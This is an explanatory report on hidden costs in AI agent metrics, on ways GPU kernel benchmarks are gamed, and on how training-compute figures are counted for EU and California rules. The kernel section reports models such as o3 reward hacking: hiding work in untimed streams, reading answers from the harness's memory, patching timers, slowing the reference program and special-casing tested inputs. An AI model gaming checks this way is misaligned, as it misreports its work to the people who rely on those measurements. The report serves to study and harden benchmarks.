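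Their main method has no cost penalty. It rewards the team for correct answers, and while training the subagents it avoids rewarding misleading reports or punishing useful ones. Compared with giving every subagent the same credit, this shortened the critical path by 24.5 percent, from 323 to 244 steps, and raised accuracy from 71.0 to 73.5 percent. Multiplying the critical steps by the speedup gives a rough estimate of total steps, which fell by only about 7 percent. Most of the reduction in the critical path therefore seems to come from doing more work in parallel, and a smaller part from doing less work overall.

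Token count and critical path length can also move in opposite directions. After Wu and colleagues trained the model, it used slightly more tokens per question (336,900 instead of 330,700) but had a slightly shorter critical path (244 steps instead of 251). Both changes are small next to the rise in accuracy from 58.0 to 73.5 percent, so the trained model looks like an improvement by either measure. The figures leave out the compute used for training, when a much larger model judged the subagents' reports, but a developer can spread that compute over every later question.

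### Keeping results out of the context

An agent can also keep its context short by processing data in code. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding out which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. Normally, the model requests each person's expenses, reads more than 2,000 lines and adds them up. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a script that fetches and totals the expenses, then returns only the names of the two or three people over budget. This reduces the data in the context from about 200 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte.

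This is mostly a real saving. A processor adds up 2,000 numbers in a fraction of a second, while a language model has to read every line and may add them up wrongly. But the expense system still has to answer the same 20 requests. The model also no longer sees the raw data, so it can't spot anything odd there, such as the same hotel bill submitted twice. Anthropic itself says the method is less useful when the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

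The average saving is smaller than in the example. On complex research tasks, token use fell by 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297. In another post, Anthropic describes a case where loading tools only as needed cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, and calls this "a time and cost saving of 98.7%". That figure is the reduction in tokens. Time and full cost need not fall in proportion, because the outside systems still take time to respond. Anthropic also acknowledges in the post that running agent-written code requires a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring, which the token count excludes.

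*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies the same idea to the user's input. Its software stores a long document outside the context and gives the model only the document's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that cuts the document into pieces and calls a language model on each one. This design keeps the main context short, but each round can launch any number of further calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this kind of system as one in which the running model's context contains only the part of the work that is currently active. No single context therefore shows how much work the whole system has done.

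Zhang and colleagues report the average cost in dollars for GPT-5 alone and for a recursive system that used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for extra calls. The recursive system's cost includes those calls.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Recursive system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about large collections of code | 24.0 points, $0.13 | 62.0 points, $0.11 |
| Classifying and counting entries in a long list | 44.0 points, $0.14 | 56.0 points, $0.43 |
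| Comparing pairs of entries in a list | 0.1 points, $0.16 | 58.0 points, $0.33 |

On the first task, the recursive system scored higher and cost less than GPT-5 alone, partly because some inputs were too long for GPT-5. On the second, it scored 12 points higher but cost three times as much, which may or may not be worth it. On the third, GPT-5 alone got almost nothing right, so its lower price is irrelevant.

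An average cost doesn't show how widely individual runs vary. The median recursive run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but the mean was higher because a few runs had difficulty reaching an answer and became expensive. When the extra calls could make further calls of their own, the average cost on the second task rose from $0.43 to $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25, and the score rose by half a point. A developer who budgeted for the typical run would be short of money after a few expensive ones.

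Token counts can even fall while answers get slower and less accurate. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested the method with the model DeepSeek v3.2 on a simple task, finding one phrase in a long text. The model alone took 3.6 seconds and was always right. With one level of extra calls, it took 89.3 seconds and was right 85 percent of the time. Adding a second level reduced token use from 25,200 to 20,100, but the time rose to 344.5 seconds and accuracy fell to 70 percent.

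Wang ran only 20 questions, once each per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences in time are very large. Some of the delay may be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues caution that running times depend heavily on the implementation and that their software makes model calls one at a time.

### Penalising tool calls

Some developers train agents to use tools less often. Wu and colleagues mention one such method, SlimSearcher, which selects efficient examples for training and adjusts the reward to encourage fewer tool calls and tokens.

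Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each tool call deducts 0.05. An agent that answers correctly after 10 searches nets 0.5 points, and one that needs only 4 nets 0.8. Dropping a search that repeats an earlier one saves points without losing information. Answering from memory also reduces the number of calls, but the agent may then guess at facts it should have looked up. Whether the reward prevents this depends on how often the guesses are wrong. If skipping four searches saves 0.2 points and lowers the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, the agent gains an average of 0.1 points by guessing.

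The agent can also put more work into each call. Moonshot's search tool accepts several queries at once, and one of Anthropic's scripts can make 20 requests from a single block of code. If the penalty covers only the lead agent's calls, one call that starts eight subagents is penalized 0.05 points, even if each subagent runs 50 searches. Counting requests where they arrive, at the search engine or the database, would close these gaps. Penalizing tokens as well as calls helps in some cases, because a search with ten queries usually returns more text than a search with one. It doesn't help if a script discards most of that text or a subagent reads it in a context whose tokens aren't counted.

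### Costs that fall on other people

A search engine may charge for each query, and that charge can appear in the agent's bill. Most websites don't charge, so their owners pay for the extra traffic. Anthropic's early agents kept searching the web for sources that didn't exist. According to Kimi, one request to its swarm can involve up to 1,500 tool calls. A duplicate search costs the developer little if it runs in parallel and returns a short result, but the website still has to handle both requests.

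Human reviewers may also have to do work that the agent skipped. In the best version of the system that Wu and colleagues trained, a judge model classified 9.9 percent of the subagents' reports as harmful, meaning they made misleading or unsupported claims. If such errors were independent, a team of eight would have a 56 percent chance of producing at least one harmful report. If neither the lead agent nor an automatic check catches it, a person has to find the mistake or accept it. Ten minutes of review at $30 an hour costs $5, which is more than half the $9.05 bill for the team of eight.

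The reported cost also leaves out failed runs. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs an average of $2 per success. One that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about $1.67 per success, so it is cheaper per success even though each attempt costs more. These averages assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success and that someone can recognise a failure, which also takes work.

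An agent's reported cost can leave out retries even when the score includes the failures. In the image and video tests in *Kimi K2.5*, GPT-5.2 produced no output in about 10 percent of cases, even after three retries, and Moonshot counted these as wrong answers. An average cost based only on completed runs would leave out up to four attempts in each of those cases.

### Published costs per task

Two well-known comparisons now report cost alongside performance. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, runs different models and agent programs through the same evaluation software and reports their accuracy and cost in dollars. Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task, which showed that GPT-6 Astra was no cheaper than its predecessor on coding tasks.

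An agent's dollar cost is harder to lower by moving work to subagents than its token count in the main context, because the developer normally pays for the subagents' tokens too. The dollar cost also reflects how many tokens a model uses, which the price per token does not. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*, a review that shares its short title with Moonshot's report, notes that the model generated 89 million output tokens in Artificial Analysis' evaluation, while the median for comparable models was 14 million. At $3 per million, that output costs $267. A model that charged $15 per million and wrote 14 million tokens would cost $210, although each of its tokens is five times as expensive.

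Like the price of a token, the cost per task is only a rough measure of the resources used. A price cut lowers it even if the agent does the same work. How re-read text is priced matters even more. Providers often give a large discount for text they have recently processed, which is why re-reading cost only $0.50 per million tokens in the eight-subagent example. If a leaderboard ignored the discount and priced re-read text at $5 per million, the single agent's cost would rise from about $7 to $57 and the team's from about $9 to $54. The team would then be cheaper than the single agent, even though neither had changed what it did.

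A benchmark's published cost per task also leaves out the time users spend checking an agent's answers. The people who run the benchmark usually have the correct answers or an automatic test, so they can check each result with little effort. Someone who asks an agent to research an unfamiliar question has neither, so they have to spend time checking the answer themselves.

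## How can a program look faster in a benchmark than it is?

Someone has to choose when a benchmark's clock starts and stops and which work it covers, and a program can look faster than it is by doing its work outside those limits. Every computer has an accurate clock, which makes running time look easier to measure than an agent's cost per task, but an accurate clock doesn't prevent this.

Most of the documented cases involve kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU) and do one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Language models spend most of their running time in kernels, so AI developers now train models to write faster ones. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* is a common test of this skill. In each of its 250 main tasks, the model receives a reference program written with PyTorch, a standard library for AI software, and must write a faster replacement.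 The evaluation harness runs both programs on random inputs, checks that their outputs match within a tolerance, and reports the speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by the replacement's.

The main processor sends jobs to the GPU and doesn't wait for them to finish. A stream is a queue of jobs that the GPU runs in order, though it can work on several streams at once. Synchronisation makes the main processor wait until the GPU has finished. A warm-up run is an untimed run before the timed ones that keeps one-off start-up delays out of the result.

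### Work in a stream without a clock

KernelBench's original harness placed a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them. If a program does its work in a second stream, the GPU reaches the end marker almost at once, without waiting for that work to finish. A program that needs 10 milliseconds but leaves only 0.1 milliseconds of work in the main stream appears to take 0.1 milliseconds, although the user still waits 10 milliseconds for the result.

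*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained on KernelBench with the measured speedup as the reward. In the first attempt, 82 of 250 generated programs used extra streams in this way, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. After the developers closed this and several other loopholes, they reported an average speedup of 3.12-fold.

The fix is to make the harness wait for every stream before it records the end time, which works only if the harness can find every stream. KernelBench's developers later wrote a test program that multiplies matrices in a separate stream, and their harness passes the test if it flags the result as suspiciously fast. *Evaluation*, the guide they published with this test, comes with a default threshold of 10 times the reference speed. A program as fast as the reference could hide four fifths of its work, appear five times faster and stay below that threshold.

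NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and bans extra streams altogether. The ban also rules out legitimate uses of extra streams, but Lin and colleagues argue that heavy kernels for language models usually gain little from them.

They also found a version of the fault that a programmer could easily produce by accident. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU jobs that a program can replay. One submission recorded its graph on one stream while its kernel ran on another. The first pass computed the right answer and stored it, but the recording was empty, so each timed replay finished in almost no time.

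### Work outside the timed run

A benchmark harness spends most of its time outside the timed runs. In Xing, Zhai and colleagues' *FlashInfer-Bench*, evaluating one kernel on one input takes 1.36 seconds on average, but the kernel itself runs for about 0.025 seconds. The rest goes to tasks such as preparing data and checking answers, which gives a program plenty of time to do work that isn't timed.

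One trick is lazy evaluation, which delays the work until after the timed run. The program returns an object that looks like a finished result but only contains instructions for computing it. The harness stops the clock and then compares the result with the reference. That comparison triggers the computation, so the answer is correct but the recorded time is close to zero. *CUDA-L1* describes a fix in which the harness checks that the output is an ordinary block of numbers already stored in memory before it stops the clock.

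Other programs do the work beforehand. A harness usually runs a kernel many times, so a program can save the result of an early run and return it later. Some programs in *CUDA-L1* stored results under the input's memory address and returned the old answer when a new input arrived at the same address. This should have failed the correctness check, but the check allowed small differences, and in a few cases the old answer was close enough to pass.

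A program can look fast without doing the computation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that returned memory where the reference program had left the correct answer.

Lin and colleagues copy the inputs and shift their memory addresses by 256 bytes for every run to prevent caching. They also check correctness several times with different random inputs. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a harness that prevents the candidate from accessing the reference outputs.

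A benchmark can reasonably exclude preparation time. If a user compiles a kernel once and runs it a million times, the compilation time hardly matters, so it is right to exclude it with a warm-up run. But excluding preparation time can mislead when the preparation is long and the program runs only a few times.

Suppose a contest times the training of a small model but not the compilation of the training program. One compiler setting shortens each of 5,000 training steps by 4 milliseconds, which saves 20 seconds of timed training but adds 30 minutes of untimed compilation. An entrant who wants to win will use it, even though anyone who trains the model once will wait almost half an hour longer. The setting saves time overall only if the same compiled program is run more than 90 times. The organisers could limit the untimed phase, ban the setting, or publish the total time next to the timed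 part.

### Fifteen calls timed as one

GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, hosts contests for the fastest kernel. One of its harnesses called the submitted kernel on 15 different problems, timed the whole batch and divided by 15. *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, by nataliakokoromyti, describes a way to exploit this. The submission records the 15 problems the first time the harness runs the batch. In later runs, it solves all 15 together during the first call and returns stored results for the other 14. If solving them together takes about as long as solving one, the reported time per call is about a fifteenth of the real time.

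The submission does solve every problem, and someone who had all 15 at once would benefit from solving them together. But the score is supposed to measure a single call, and a kernel in normal use can't start on problems it hasn't received.

An earlier proposal was to copy and shuffle the data before each batch, but the exploit could get around this by using the problems' shapes to recognise them. In February 2026, nataliakokoromyti proposed timing each call separately, waiting for the GPU to finish after each one and checking every result, and estimated that this would add about 5 microseconds per call.

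When another contributor, G-structure, tried it on an honest kernel, the measured time rose from about 23 microseconds to 266, so the harness was mostly measuring its own synchronisation. A contest run this way would reward the kernels that the measurement slowed least. G-structure suggested computing a short fingerprint of the output as soon as a call returns and again at the end of the batch. If the two differ, the submission filled in the result after the call returned. With this check, the honest kernel measured 26.6 microseconds. The fingerprint samples only part of the output and relies on the kernel working in the current stream, so the check would also need a rule about streams.

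The proposal came too late for one contest and was still open in April 2026. The contest's round on this kind of kernel was due to end on 13 February, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Hackathon Terms and Conditions*, and the contributors were still discussing the repair ten days later.

### A timer that the program can change

Many harnesses run the submitted program and the timer in the same Python process. Python lets a program replace almost any function while it runs, including the ones that read the clock. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a submission could make KernelBench's timing function always return zero, which would make its measured speedup infinite.

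METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar case in a real evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel. o3's program searched the test harness's memory for the correct answer, which the harness had already calculated, and returned it. The program also switched off synchronisation, so the timer stopped without waiting for the GPU to finish.

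o3 cheated in every run of one of METR's research-engineering tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of runs across a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests that the difference arose partly because the model could read the whole scoring function in the research-engineering tasks. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast kernel followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. Shetty and Jain (2025) report that models also exploited the evaluation software in GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up existing programs, so the problem isn't confined to kernels.

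A program can also raise its measured speedup by slowing down the program it is compared with. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent attack KernelBench. The agent read the harness's code, found the reference program in memory, and made it perform useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The reported speedup was 93,862-fold, although the submitted kernel was no faster than before.

Running the timer in a separate process would keep a submission from tampering with it, but this is hard to do for GPU kernels. According to GPU MODE's *PyGPUBench*, the markers used for precise timing have to be recorded in the same process as the kernel. *PyGPUBench* therefore puts the timing code in a compiled extension, which is harder to alter than Python, and runs the whole measurement in a process separate from the main program. It writes the results to a file whose name it deletes before the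 submission starts, so the submission can't reopen the file.

GPU MODE admits that a sophisticated program could still interfere with the timer, since the two share memory. It assumes that a language model is unlikely to write a compiled, low-level exploit. That assumption looks weak, because Lin and colleagues had already received submissions containing precompiled machine code disguised as text, which let the submissions avoid source code review.

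### Is the reported speed possible?

A harness can also check whether the hardware could have run that fast. *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an Nvidia H100 chip. This takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The chip can perform at most about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data to and from memory needs at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the chip can do both at once, so the larger figure is the limit. A measured time below 0.138 milliseconds means something is wrong.

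Lin and colleagues build this limit into the score, which is

(T_b − T_limit) / ((T_k − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit))

T_k is the kernel's measured time, T_b is the time of a strong existing kernel, and T_limit is the shortest time the hardware allows. If T_b is 100 microseconds and T_limit is 50 microseconds, a kernel scores 0.5 if it takes 100 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, and 1 if it takes 50. A time below T_limit leads to an inspection instead of a higher score.

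Comparing a kernel's speed with the hardware's limit also gives a better idea of how good a kernel is when it doesn't exploit the benchmark. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel could be 10 times faster than the PyTorch reference and still be more than 10 times slower than the hardware allows, so a large speedup may only mean that the reference was slow.

The limit catches only extreme cases. If a kernel needs 0.3 milliseconds for the matrix example but half its work goes untimed, the measured time is 0.15 milliseconds, which is possible, so the check misses it. The check can also raise a false alarm. Lin and colleagues calculate the limit from the size of the inputs and ignore their values, so a kernel that exploits repeated values might legitimately beat it.

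Some developers look for implausible speedups instead. KernelBench's guide says that anything above a twofold speedup is highly unlikely, although its automatic warning starts at tenfold. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, checked for known tricks while training a model on KernelBench. The trained model's best of 16 attempts per task had an average speedup of 1.10, which makes the 18-fold figure look implausible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, cap the speedup at 3 when they calculate the reward, so a fake speedup can still raise the reward, but only as much as a threefold speedup would.

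Repeating a measurement reduces the effect of noise but doesn't catch these tricks. CUDA-L1 reran any program with a speedup above 3 on a second GPU and accepted the result if the two measurements differed by less than 10 percent. A program that hides its work in another stream would get the same false speedup on both GPUs.

### How well do the defences work?

Static checks inspect the code before it runs. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses them to reject programs that alter timing functions or don't define a kernel of their own. The harness also includes an instruction telling the agent not to cheat, but the paper doesn't count this as enforcement.

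A program can pass a static check even if its kernel never runs. Liu and colleagues examined an earlier model, AutoTriton, whose developers gave no reward to programs without the marker that identifies a kernel. The model learned to write a kernel without using it, and about 10 percent of its programs on KernelBench's simplest tasks still cheated. Liu and colleagues therefore record which kernels the GPU runs and reject any program that runs none. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of AI chip, gives credit for speed only when the harness can trace the measured time to the submitted kernel.

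Lin and colleagues used static checks, runtime checks and a language model that reviewed the code, and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. The most common reason, in 259 cases, was that the kernel used less precise arithmetic than the task required. Such a kernel does run faster, but its results are less accurate. Altered timing functions accounted for 134 cases, unrecorded streams for 100 and cached results for 67.

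Rejections don't show how many cheats got through. Zhong and colleagues measured this by attacking KernelBench before and after an automated repair process. In that process, one AI agent looked for exploits, a second patched the harness against each one, and a third step checked that a legitimate solution still passed. For the attacks, they used a stronger model. After the repair, its success rate fell from 62 percent to zero when it tried 15 published exploits, and from 76 percent to zero when it had to find its own.

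At first, the repaired harness also rejected every legitimate kernel that Zhong and colleagues tested. One patch had blocked the standard PyTorch function for loading a custom kernel. Nobody noticed because the process had checked each patch with the reference program, which never uses that function and so still passed. After Zhong and colleagues relaxed two of the defences, 98 percent of one model's legitimate attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

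The zero also depends on the definition of a successful attack. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack only if the reported speedup was at least 12-fold, so an attack that faked a fivefold speedup would have counted as a failure. They set the threshold partly to exclude kernels that used less precise arithmetic. The method worked less well on Terminal Bench, a set of more varied computer tasks. There, the success rate of unaided attacks fell from 39 to 17 percent, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76 to 65 percent.

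Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, added static rules, hardware limits and a language-model reviewer to three live contests for AMD chips. Hacked submissions fell from 3.45 percent of about 142,000 to 0.37 percent of about 41,000. Entrants may have changed their behaviour because they knew about the checks, or they may have found tricks that nobody recognised. The two rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

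Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, looked for violations in 716 kernels, including some they had built as tests, and found no false timings. This is weak evidence that hidden streams are rare, because their method missed a test program that hid its work in another stream. Six existing checkers rejected between 5 and 12 percent of the kernels that the audit had passed, so even a harness that lets many cheats through can reject honest work.

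### Gaming, overfitting and honest error

A correct time can still be misleading, because the program may be slow on inputs that nobody timed. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models write kernels for scientific computing and cryptography on Apple chips. A model proposed a new version, the harness timed it on a few known configurations (such as particular input sizes), and the search kept it if its score improved. At the end, Gallego timed the winner once on a configuration the search had never used.

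The search improved the measured speed by at least 5 percent in 53 cases. In 16 of these, or 30 percent, the gain didn't carry over to the held-out configuration.

| Why the gain didn't carry over | Cases | Example: speedup on known configurations | Speedup on the held-out one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only for the known configurations | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Gave wrong results on others | 2 | 36.5 | failed the correctness check |
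| Used a method that suited only the known data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| The held-out configuration left no room for improvement | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

In the first example, one parameter was 2 in all the known configurations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value and described it as "the benchmark case". When the parameter was 3, the kernel was slower than the one the search started from. Nobody had told the models to game the test, and the task description explicitly asked for code that handled every value.

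Gallego classes such cases as gaming, and the kernels whose method suited only the known data or sizes as overfitting. The boundary isn't always clear. One of the nine kernels had no special case for the known configurations, but the model had rewritten a shared routine in a way that sped up the tested mode and made another mode three times slower. The model never mentioned the other mode in its reasoning. Gallego counts this as tuning for the test, but it looks much like an ordinary oversight.

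Tuning for particular sizes can also be good engineering. Xing and colleagues define their tasks narrowly so that developers can optimise a kernel for the exact sizes a real model uses, and their software uses the kernel only where it fits. Whether a specialised kernel is a cheat depends on what users were promised.

A held-out test works only if the held-out case stays hidden from the model. Three of Gallego's task descriptions revealed it by mistake, and in four more kernels a model wrote a separate fast path for it. These kernels passed the test, so the 30 percent figure doesn't include them. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the search, all four fast paths disappeared.

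A benchmark can produce false speedups even when no one cheats. Many of KernelBench's original tasks took only a few microseconds, so starting a kernel could take longer than the work it did. Suppose starting takes 10 microseconds and the work takes 4. A kernel that does the work twice as fast lowers the total from 14 to 12, so the measured speedup is 1.17 instead of 2. The developers enlarged the tasks so that most would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds, and one task went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

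Other tasks had answers that didn't depend on the input values. For example, one calculation turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and then averages them, which always gives 1 divided by the length of the list. A program can return this constant and be correct with almost no computation. The shortcut is real, and whoever chose the task is at fault.

Even a correctly timed speedup on a sensible task may come from someone else's work. Li and colleagues found that 136 of the 241 CUDA-L1 kernels they examined used existing libraries for core parts of the task. The researchers' rules prohibited this, but CUDA-L1's instructions contained no general ban on it. A user who only wants a faster program has no reason to mind, but in a benchmark meant to measure a model's skill at writing kernels, the model would get credit for work that library developers did years ago.

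## What does a training-compute figure count?

Lawmakers in the EU and California use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which AI models need closer oversight. The unit is the FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers have extra duties for models above the legal threshold, so they have a reason to prefer a low figure. They can sometimes get one without doing less computing, because the figure depends on which operations count as training, and every set of rules leaves some out.

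The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of widespread harm to public health, safety or society. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer of such a model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

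California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a written safety framework, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

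### Why regulators count operations

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) repeats the usual reasons for using compute. It correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The Commission adds that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate.

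Training compute is useful mainly because it can be estimated early. A developer reserves its chips before training begins, so it can usually predict whether a model will cross the compute threshold, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will. A test of the model's abilities can't give this warning before training because there is no model to test.

The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, and the EU threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California excludes models below its threshold, and each year a state agency recommends changes to the law's scope to the legislature. A developer that gets its figure below the threshold therefore gains more certainty in California than in the EU.

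### Two ways to estimate compute

The Commission accepts any method that is accurate enough and describes two. One starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6·P·D

Training compute in FLOP is C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (the forward pass) and about four when the software works out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6·10²⁴ FLOP.

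The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N·L·H·U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the most operations one chip can perform per second, and U is the average fraction of that maximum the chips achieve. If 10,000 chips, each with a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40 percent of that maximum for 1.5 million seconds (a little over 17 days), the result is again 6·10²⁴ FLOP.

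The two methods don't always agree. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it recalculates all of them, each parameter takes part in about eight operations per token instead of six. A run measured at 8·10²⁴ FLOP by the first method could come to 1.07·10²⁵ by the second, which is above the EU threshold. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, so a developer working from chip records can subtract it.

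The first formula, 6·P·D, also assumes that the model uses every parameter once per token. A looped model reuses its layers, so it does more arithmetic than the formula counts. The Commission offers this formula only for some models. Its more general rule multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each.

Any estimate may be off by up to 30 percent of the reported figure, provided the developer uses its best judgement and documents its assumptions. A developer could thus report 8·10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04·10²⁵. The margin makes sense because developers have to make the estimate before training ends, but a reported figure near the threshold may not show which side the true figure is on, even when everyone agrees on what to count.

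### Three sets of counting rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published the earliest of the three sets, an *Issue Brief* that recommends a fairly narrow count. Casper and colleagues criticised it and proposed seven principles for a much broader count. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 fall between the two. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

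In May 2026, the Commission's page still listed only the July 2025 version. Two months later, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gave 10²³ FLOP as the current guideline for when a model counts as general-purpose.

Much of the disagreement concerns two common techniques, synthetic data and distillation. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generates. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger.

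| Compute spent on | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | No explicit rule | Counts |
| Publicly accessible synthetic data | Doesn't count | No explicit rule | Doesn't count if others made it and it is free |
| Training the teacher | Doesn't count | No explicit rule | Counts |
| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during training | Doesn't count | No explicit rule | Counts |
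| Recomputation to save memory | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Discarded versions of the model | Doesn't count if people only learned lessons from them | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Safety tests | Doesn't count | No explicit rule | Doesn't count if they only reduce risks to society |

Some of the entries for Casper and colleagues follow from their general principle of counting all the compute a developer uses to develop a model. All three sets allow estimates. The Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent, and Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each estimate in a report.

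The Forum and the Commission both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A chip can usually perform low-precision operations faster, so the same FLOP figure can represent different amounts of chip time and electricity.

### One model, four totals

Suppose a company trains a model with 6·10²⁴ FLOP. It uses another 6·10²⁴ FLOP to generate synthetic data, which it keeps private, and trains the model on only the best tenth. The data comes from the company's own teacher model, which took 5·10²⁵ FLOP to train.

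| What counts | Total in FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| The training run only, as when the synthetic data is public | 6·10²⁴ | No |
| The training run and the data the company kept | 6.6·10²⁴ | No |
| The training run and all the private data (the Commission's rule) | 1.2·10²⁵ | Yes |
| All of that and the teacher's training | 6.2·10²⁵ | Yes |

The largest total is more than ten times the smallest, although the model and the work behind it are the same in every row. The Commission counts the discarded nine tenths of the samples because the company had to generate them all to find the best ones. That reasoning is sound, because this selection is part of how the company gets good data, and a rule that counted only the kept samples would leave out the compute used to generate the rest.

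The company could get below the threshold by actually using less compute. If it learned to recognise bad samples early and stopped generating them halfway through each one, it might cut data generation to 3·10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 9·10²⁴.

The company could also publish its synthetic data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That reason fits data found on the web, but it is weak when the developer generated the data itself and knows how much compute it took. Publishing would lower the count from 1.2·10²⁵ to 6·10²⁴ without saving any operations, a leakage rate of 100 percent. However, it would also give the data to competitors, which might be enough to deter the company.

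Casper and colleagues saw a similar gap in their own exemption for open resources. A developer could release a half-finished model, download it again and leave the compute used to train it out of the count. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before it began developing the new model.

The company can also move work into the teacher. Suppose it spends an extra 5·10²⁴ FLOP on training the teacher, and the better data reduces the student's training compute by 3·10²⁴. The student's count falls to 9·10²⁴, while the company's total compute rises by 2·10²⁴. The leakage rate is about 167 percent.

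This doesn't always free the company from oversight, because the teacher is far above the threshold and the duties apply to it if the company sells access to it in the EU. A teacher that stays inside the company is harder to classify. The AI Act exempts models used for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others. Producing training data might count as either research and development or an essential internal process.

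The guidelines also leave it to developers to distinguish discarded samples, which count, from failed experiments in generating synthetic data, which don't. If the company generated its data in ten batches and threw away nine, it could try to call those nine failed experiments, which would reduce its total to 6.6·10²⁴. The Commission could object that comparing the batches improved the data, but it would first have to know about them, and a developer whose own count is below the threshold doesn't have to send a notification.

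### Training on top of someone else's model

A developer can also start from a model that another company has trained. The European Commission normally treats that developer as responsible for the modified model only if the developer's own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Compute used for changes that the original company makes, or pays someone else to make, counts toward the original model's total.

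Suppose company A trains a model with 9·10²⁴ FLOP and releases it. Company B, acting independently, trains it further with 2.9·10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 1.19·10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold, but A's compute is below it and B's is just under a third of A's. The presumption of systemic risk would apply to neither company, although the Commission could still designate the model. The guidelines describe the one-third rule as indicative and state that few modifications currently reach it.

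If B used 4·10²⁴ FLOP instead, it would become responsible for the new model. The Commission asks developers to include the compute behind any existing parameters they build on, so B's total would be 1.3·10²⁵. Casper and colleagues would count only B's 4·10²⁴ if A's model was free and open. They argue that the history of open models is often impossible to trace, and that such models are available to everyone.

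Their exemption makes sense for judging what B has added, but a regulator assessing the finished model's capabilities also needs to know about A's 9·10²⁴. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem, since a little more training can change a capable model substantially. They point to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which had a second threshold for further training of models it already covered.

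They also define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so A and B couldn't avoid the threshold by agreeing to split the work.

### DeepSeek's $6 million

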